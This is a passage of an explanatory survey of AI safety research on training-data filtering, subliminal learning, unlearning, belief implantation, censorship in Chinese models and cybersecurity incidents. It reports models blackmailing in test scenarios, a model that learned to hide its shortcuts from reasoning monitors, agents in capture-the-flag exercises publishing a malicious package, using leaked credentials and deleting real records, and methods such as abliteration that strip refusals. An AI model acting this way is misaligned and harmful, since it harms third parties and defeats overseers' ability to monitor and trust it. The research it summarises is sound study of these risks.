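Better labels could fix these errors, but the objection from Li and colleagues applies even to a filter that removes only real abuse. They cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which found that toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. A model that cannot recognise abuse is little use for moderating a forum, and it may also miss abuse in its own answers.

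### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep a harmful page's subject and change how the page treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 in forms such as podcasts and classroom lessons. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching with no explanation, and the rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

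The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the style of ordinary educational web pages.

Finally, they inserted a warning marker at random points in the harmful text, so the model learned to predict the marker in dangerous text. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

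Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of data and gave them all similar safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied with such requests after the fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
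|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and guided writing | about 8% |

Training only on safe pages made the model five points more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is the most direct evidence that filtering can make behavior worse, but the effect is modest.

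The larger improvements came from what the researchers added. The refusal dialogues show an assistant turning down the kind of request that appears in the test, so they may have worked as early safety training, whether or not the model also needed to learn about harm. Each row also builds on the one above it, so the moral lessons might have had a larger or smaller effect if the team had added them before the refusals.

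The warning markers had to be in the pretraining text to work well. When the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, the model complied about 30% of the time. The markers' full benefit also depends on the program that discards risky continuations, and whoever runs the model can switch that program off.

### When the rewritten text should start

Five members of the same team then asked whether a model should see the rewritten material from the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe pages alone and added the rewritten pages, refusals and markers at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never.

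Before any post-training, the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe of the four when it generated text normally. The models that began with safe pages and got the other material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the other material at 20% worked best. But when the researchers used the program that discards risky continuations, including that material from the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant.

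Training only on safe pages also left gaps in the models' knowledge. The model trained on the rewritten material from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model never trained on it. Their average scores across seven standard tests were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

These results agree with Maini and colleagues' finding, but both studies use the same data and model design, so they are not a fully independent check. A model that starts later also sees less of the added material, which makes the effects of timing and quantity hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the models that saw the most weren't always the safest.

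Their experiment also complicates the theory that models behave better when they represent harm more distinctly. Probes separated safe and harmful text most cleanly in the models that had the added material from the start, but those models weren't the safest in ordinary use, so distinct representation isn't enough by itself. It may help mainly when a developer has a tool that uses it, such as steering or the warning marker.

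### Deleting bad examples from post-training

Post-training data looks easier to clean, because there is far less of it and the developer usually chose every example. It may also matter more. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team then compared the results with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

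The two kinds of model scored similarly on tests of alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating on coding tasks. The team concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety properties. They warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which this comparison can't show.

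The obvious way to remove a bad trait produced by supervised fine-tuning is to delete the examples that display it and train again. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this on Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They fine-tuned a version with 7 billion weights on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored how much each example contributed to a habit, using several methods, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

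For most habits, removing the examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't make the model use such phrases less. The model also used bold in as many answers as before, even after the researchers deleted every bold mark from the training data. Refusal was the exception, becoming less common when the researchers removed the relevant examples and returning when they put them back.

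Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up most of these habits in midtraining, which for Olmo 3 includes examples of assistants answering questions. Fine-tuning would then bring out an assistant character, habits included, that the model had already learned. This explanation is supported by the fact that fine-tuning only on coding problems also produced several of the habits, including the tendency to present both sides. But their fine-tuning was brief, and only 49% of the resulting model's responses passed as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published version of Olmo 3. Most of the habits were also stylistic, so the findings might not apply to dangerous behavior.

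### Why changing the teacher worked

Developers often train one model, called the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits of Gemini models that may come from this process. The models express distress when users repeatedly tell them they are wrong, they doubt that the year is 2026, and they resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

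The interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, changing only the source of the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and blackmailed people. When the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, both traits largely disappeared. Distress fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the source of the answers made little difference.

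Next the team looked for the answers responsible. Dates came up in 734 of the 10,000 cases. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to make the student doubt the date, and doing the reverse removed the trait. But when the team deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to everything else, the student still doubted the date almost as much as before. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

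Deleting an example doesn't teach the student model what to do instead. The student will still get questions about dates, and its responses will depend on the rest of its training, in this case thousands of other answers by Gemini. Replacing the example gives the student a different response to learn.

This doesn't explain how the remaining answers carry the trait. Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why deletion fails, and the experiments support some more than others.

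| Possible reason | Bearing of the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild versions of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| Unrelated answers carry the teacher's traits (subliminal learning) | The team doubts it, because teacher and student started from different weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
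| The student infers a whole character from the answers, and the trait comes with it | Still possible |
| The prompts never cover the situation, so pretraining decides | Possible for distress, not the main cause of the other two |
| The choice of prompts causes the trait, whoever answers them | Possible for distress, not the main cause of the other two |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the later data | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail, since other teachers removed them |

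Olmo's clean record on blackmail may reflect a lack of ability more than good character, because it almost never identified the opportunity. The student trained on Olmo's answers also identified it somewhat less often than other students. But when it did, it was the least likely to go ahead with blackmail, so lack of ability doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, define subliminal learning as a student model acquiring a teacher model's trait from data with no meaningful connection to that trait. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

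Bad behavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to induce emergent misalignment, then used it as the teacher. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output before training the student on it. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead, the researchers deleted every wrong answer and anything that looked suspicious, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

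Cloud and colleagues also prove that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument, for a student that minimises squared error, is short. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small step of imitation changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

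Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away, whatever the text is about. The argument holds only if J is the same for both models, so they must share a starting point. It covers one small step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait survives a long training run.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, which is why Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains its results. That reason became less conclusive when Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer, though usually much weaker, between small models with different starting weights, training data and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded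 that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt: one student named the wolf about 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with none, close to its original 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary, but Nief and colleagues still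 have good evidence that the effect is fragile.

When transfer does occur, a filter that judges one example at a time may not detect its source. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's number sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. The signal lies in the overall frequencies, so no single sequence in such a dataset looks suspicious.

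Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words and then had it answer ordinary requests. After a student model was trained on 11,000 of the filtered answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points from about 27%. Letter counting is harmless, but the result suggests that developers need to know which model generated their training data as well as what the data contains.

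### What decides whether filtering helps

The effect of removing harmful examples depends mostly on the type of harm. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, removed a single scientific subject. Sam and colleagues cite it as an example of earlier work that filtered out all unsafe content, and they treat their model trained on safe pages as equivalent to that work. But insults and fraudulent emails take no rare knowledge, so filtering left their model able to do harm, with fewer examples of anyone declining to.

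Filtering can still remove bad behavior when the developer can identify its source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. An AI judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing them brought the rate to zero. The same judge had failed on most of Olmo's behaviors, which probably had no single source.

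The amount of bad data has different effects in pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues needed billions of tokens of abuse in pretraining to get the full benefit, but a few examples can do harm in fine-tuning. When Google DeepMind used Gemini's answers for 89 of the 10,000 prompts, ones where Gemini or Olmo had refused a request, the student model blackmailed more often. In Rosser and Lee's test, a less accurate filter missed about a quarter of the bad financial advice, and the model still misbehaved 2.7% of the time.

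Later training can reverse the result. The 4chan model behaved worse than the clean one before steering and better afterwards. Similarly, in Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on stories about bad AI behaved better than the unfiltered one only after post-training. Maini and colleagues' models all refused nearly every harmful request just after safety training, and large differences appeared only after a small amount of further training on mathematics. A developer who tested them before that step would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference.

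The evidence that filtering makes models behave worse comes from models with fewer than 2 billion weights, none of which went through the long reinforcement learning that current commercial models receive. In OpenAI's larger test, that kind of training mattered more than which stories about AI a model was trained on. It could also outweigh whatever a model learns from 4chan.

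## What happens when a finished model is retrained to forget, deny or believe something?

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before training starts. A developer who decides later, or who starts from another company's open-weight model, has to change a finished model instead. Changing the answer a model gives is fairly easy, but finding out what happened to the knowledge behind the answer is harder.

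Suppose a developer retrains a model so that it stops telling people to bake cakes at 350°F. The model may no longer have that fact, or it may still have it but refuse to share it or answer 450°F instead. The retraining may also have replaced the fact with a new one, so that the model uses 450°F even when it writes a recipe or programs an oven. Researchers call this last case a change of belief, where "belief" means a pattern in how the model behaves and processes information, whether or not it has a mind.

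To tell these results apart, researchers ask about the fact indirectly, argue with the model, or train it briefly on something else, then check whether the old answer comes back.

| Result of retraining | Direct question | Roundabout question, or training on something else | Task that depends on the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | A guess or no answer | Still a guess or no answer | Fails or guesses |
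| Knows but refuses | Refusal | Often the true answer | Uses the truth unless the task sets off a refusal |
| Knows but says otherwise | False answer | Often the true answer | May use the truth |
| Believes something different | False answer | The same false answer | Uses the falsehood |

A model that scores 5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25% almost certainly knows the right answers, because it couldn't otherwise avoid them so reliably.

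### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its prediction loss. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the opposite for text in the forget domain:

Training: w ← w − η∇L

Unlearning: w ← w + η∇L

Here w is the model's weights, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The loss on a correct answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Each halving of p adds about 0.69 to the loss, so the loss has no maximum. Running the method for too long can ruin the model's general abilities. Many versions therefore also train the model to keep predicting text in the retain domain well. Other versions train it to say that it doesn't know.

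*K-Bench* (2026), which tests 13 unlearning methods, contrasts this family with methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by editing its internal activity. The latter preserve general ability but may suppress an answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

Methods that change the weights often have the same weakness. The loss depends only on the probability of the answer, which falls whether the model loses the fact or just stops retrieving it. Blocking retrieval probably takes a smaller change, and fine-tuning tends to make small changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay very close to their original weights, which fits the "wrapper" explanation above.

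In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked it about others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. If the knowledge had been removed, relearning the date of one battle shouldn't help with the date of another, but the training restored 88% of the model's original accuracy on the other facts. Unlearning seemed more durable when the facts had been learned in recent fine-tuning instead of pretraining, so tests that use newly taught facts may overstate how well a method works.

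Later retraining attacks support the same conclusion, since they overcame circuit breaking and RMU more easily than filtering. Yet *K-Bench* notes that weight-based methods still rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions show how much it knows, which Deeb and Roger's test undermines. Developers can avoid the problem by filtering before training or by confining a subject to weights they can delete, but both require planning ahead.

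### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

A developer who can't erase a fact might instead train the model to believe a false one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had developed. A language model first writes thousands of documents from an imagined world in which the false fact is true. For the cake example, these might be textbooks, news articles and academic papers that all treat 450°F as correct and explain why it works.

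For each of 24 false facts, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model brought up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They compared this method with two others. One stated the fact in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by Claude. The other, AlphaEdit, directly edits the weights associated with a fact.

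AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Both the system prompt and the documents led models to apply the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

Slocum and colleagues tested both methods by telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. The models with a system prompt often abandoned the fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and often argued back with details from the invented world.

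How well an implanted belief held depended on how plausible it was. The table also gives results from a strict test that trained probes (the simple classifiers described earlier) to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using a model's internal activity.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Did the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
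| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Mostly yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Mostly yes |

A model can also pass one test of belief and fail another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated it.

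Reasoning for longer made almost no difference to whether a model kept an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it think for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on the implanted 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself beyond that point, so the result is little evidence about newer models that can reason productively for much longer. Still, the method worked better on larger models, and it worked even on models that knew about it.

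Probes alone can't show whether a model believes something. A standard set of probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classed most implanted falsehoods as true even when the falsehoods came only from a system prompt. Models readily abandoned those system-prompt falsehoods when challenged. The stricter probes may detect a quirk of the training text rather than a belief, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

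*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make beliefs set by a prompt as deep as beliefs set by training. The researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents, each paired with a system prompt stating the relevant fact, so that a developer could later change the fact by changing the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs were easier to argue the model out of over several turns than beliefs from training on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

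An outsider may be able to discover an implanted belief by comparing the retrained model with the original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* made this comparison for 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had been implanted with false facts. The researchers fed both versions of each model random web text and measured how their internal activity differed on the first five tokens. One model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the difference to its activity, the model wrote about baking in answer to unrelated requests. An AI agent given these clues was over 30 times better at identifying details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes weakened the implanted belief too. The method also needs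 the original weights, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

### Models that know but deny

Many models from Chinese developers give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models lack the facts or conceal them.

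The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. To score the answers, they used more than 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1-mini had stated repeatedly and a second model had checked. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as known if the model being tested stated it more often than contradicted it.

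The smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts before it was fine-tuned on examples of honest answers about other subjects, and 73% afterward. The fine-tuning data didn't cover the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights. This is the same reasoning as in Deeb and Roger's test, applied to censorship instead of unlearning.

Simpler methods worked as well. One was to put 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. Another was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a document that contrasts a censored Chinese AI with an unbiased one. Both also got larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, to state many more true facts, though no method eliminated false answers. The document method's success suggests that part of the censorship is tied to the assistant character, and that the model can write accurately as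 someone else.

The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged its accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller Qwen model said its answer was inaccurate more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Unlike the censored models, most of Slocum and colleagues' models typically failed to find the implanted error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

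Refusals are harder to interpret than false answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person. A refusal may also reflect general caution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore changed only the place names in requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The table shows how often models refused in English.

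| Origin of the four models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels, even though it evidently had the knowledge to plan a petition.

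The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people. Refusals rose from 32.6% for requests that only expressed an opinion to 59.7% for requests that helped people act together. For activity in support of the government, they rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. For matched activities with no political content, organising raised refusals by only eight percentage points. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

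These comparisons rule out a simple reluctance to name places, but they don't identify the cause. Liu and colleagues consider three possibilities: overcaution by developers facing vague rules, safety training that spread to politics, and training text that includes state media. American models also refused more when the setting was China, perhaps because organising there is riskier for the user. When the researchers compared the two groups on harmful requests, they found only weak evidence that Chinese models were especially strict about politics. About a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two equal groups gave a difference at least as large as the actual split did.

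Counting refusals can also miss censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. In a separate set of English requests, an automated search found rewordings that overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals, though these results are preliminary.

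Some of the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 seems to have come from late in its training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them and had no equivalent set for V3.

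### Taking the censorship out

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. eWeek quoted the company as saying it couldn't use R1's reasoning abilities without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship. According to the *R1 1776* page on the software directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and gathered about 40,000 user prompts in several languages. It then trained the model on answers to those prompts, which included sound written reasoning.

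Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples, which human annotators and AI judges used to measure how often a model evades or sanitises its answers. The company also checked that R1 had kept its mathematical and reasoning abilities. Because Perplexity chose the censored topics itself, success on this test doesn't rule out censorship of topics it missed. Casademunt and colleagues cite work by Rager and colleagues that found refusals in line with Chinese Communist Party policy even in "decensored" models.

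Other developers have tried to find and remove the weights most associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that both approaches have produced models that answer political questions and keep most of their abilities. It concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but is also not a separate layer that can be lifted off a neutral model.

Removing political restrictions could weaken other safeguards, and the risk depends on the method. In abliteration, a developer finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing and deletes it from the weights. Developers usually locate this direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the method removes refusals to help with weapons as well as to discuss Tiananmen Square. Fine-tuning on factual answers is more selective but still carries some risk. Casademunt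 and colleagues found that training a censored model even on ordinary chat data made it more truthful, possibly by undoing its censorship training. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, harmless training on mathematics similarly weakened refusals of dangerous requests.

R1 had fairly weak safeguards even before Perplexity retrained it to remove censorship. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the original model gave harmful responses to 58.8% of requests for misinformation, and that it was significantly less safe than DeepSeek-V3 on chemical and biological weapons. A dangerous answer from Perplexity's version therefore doesn't show that the retraining caused it. Showing that would require comparing both versions on the same requests.

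### Political words and insecure code

Political restrictions might also affect work unrelated to politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It used 121 variations of the system prompt, some of which said the code was for a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, and ran each combination of task and prompt five times. It downloaded the full model and ran it directly to exclude the effects of any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

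R1 wrote insecure code 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt gave no such details. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. R1's code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares 68 insecure programs with about 48, each out of 250 answers. If the answers were independent, one or two of the 120 altered prompts would show an increase that large by chance. The repeated pattern across Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is more convincing. An AI judge graded the code and agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers, but random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

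CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its code, a form of emergent misalignment. A less political explanation is that the model writes the code it predicts for each setting, and predicts less polished code for a small organisation in a remote region. CrowdStrike's list of places included the United States, Hong Kong and Taiwan but no remote region without political significance in China, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Running the same tasks on Perplexity's version would help, because an effect that depends on censorship training should be smaller there.

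CrowdStrike found a similar and often stronger pattern in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests that a model can pick up the association by training on R1's answers. But Casademunt and colleagues found that this smaller model told political falsehoods much less often than R1, so the two effects don't always occur together.

The refusals give clearer evidence of hidden ability. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In its reasoning, R1 sometimes wrote that the group was sensitive and that it would focus on the technical question, then drafted a detailed plan, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the model's weights.

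### A penalty that taught silence

That mismatch was visible because R1's written reasoning could be read. Developers use such reasoning to catch models cheating, but training can teach a model to leave out the evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

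Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model used words associated with cheating 61% less often over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

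If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the cheating had got worse.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

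Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The risk may be greater for models that can easily control that writing. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

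## How does a running system behave when information is withheld from it or is false?

Once a model is in use, its behaviour also depends on the information in its prompt and what it can reach with its tools. Tools can supply facts that a filter kept out of training, but a prompt can be wrong or leave out something the model needs. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during several security tests. The investigations that followed are the best evidence so far of how capable models act when information about their situation is false or missing.

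Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of these incidents. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

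### Four exercises that reached the real internet

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter its owner's database.

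Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its target shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried to quit, but the command didn't work, and it then entered a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. By September the company had revised this view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

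To check what Mythos 5 could have known, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, called 72% simulated, and said nothing either way about the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. But even among the outputs the original classified, it called fewer than 2% real.

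As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after it decided to publish the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it published, almost none did.

The other models went wrong in different ways. The research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays.

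Anthropic judged these actions misaligned despite the models' false belief. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency, which is unlikely to be part of such an exercise. In the models' favour, they pursued no goal beyond the exercise and did not try to hide what they had done.

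### Which information changed what the models did

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and ran the models again from key moments. When it added stronger signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. The table shows the effect of other additions.

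| Model | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the exercise's limits, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
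| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It engaged the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | It engaged the target in 23%, almost always only to read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged the target |

Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, and it responded to information about permission but not to further evidence about the company. Mythos 5 responded to plain statements, but reminders had less effect after it had worked for a few turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it.

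### Telling a model that its target is real

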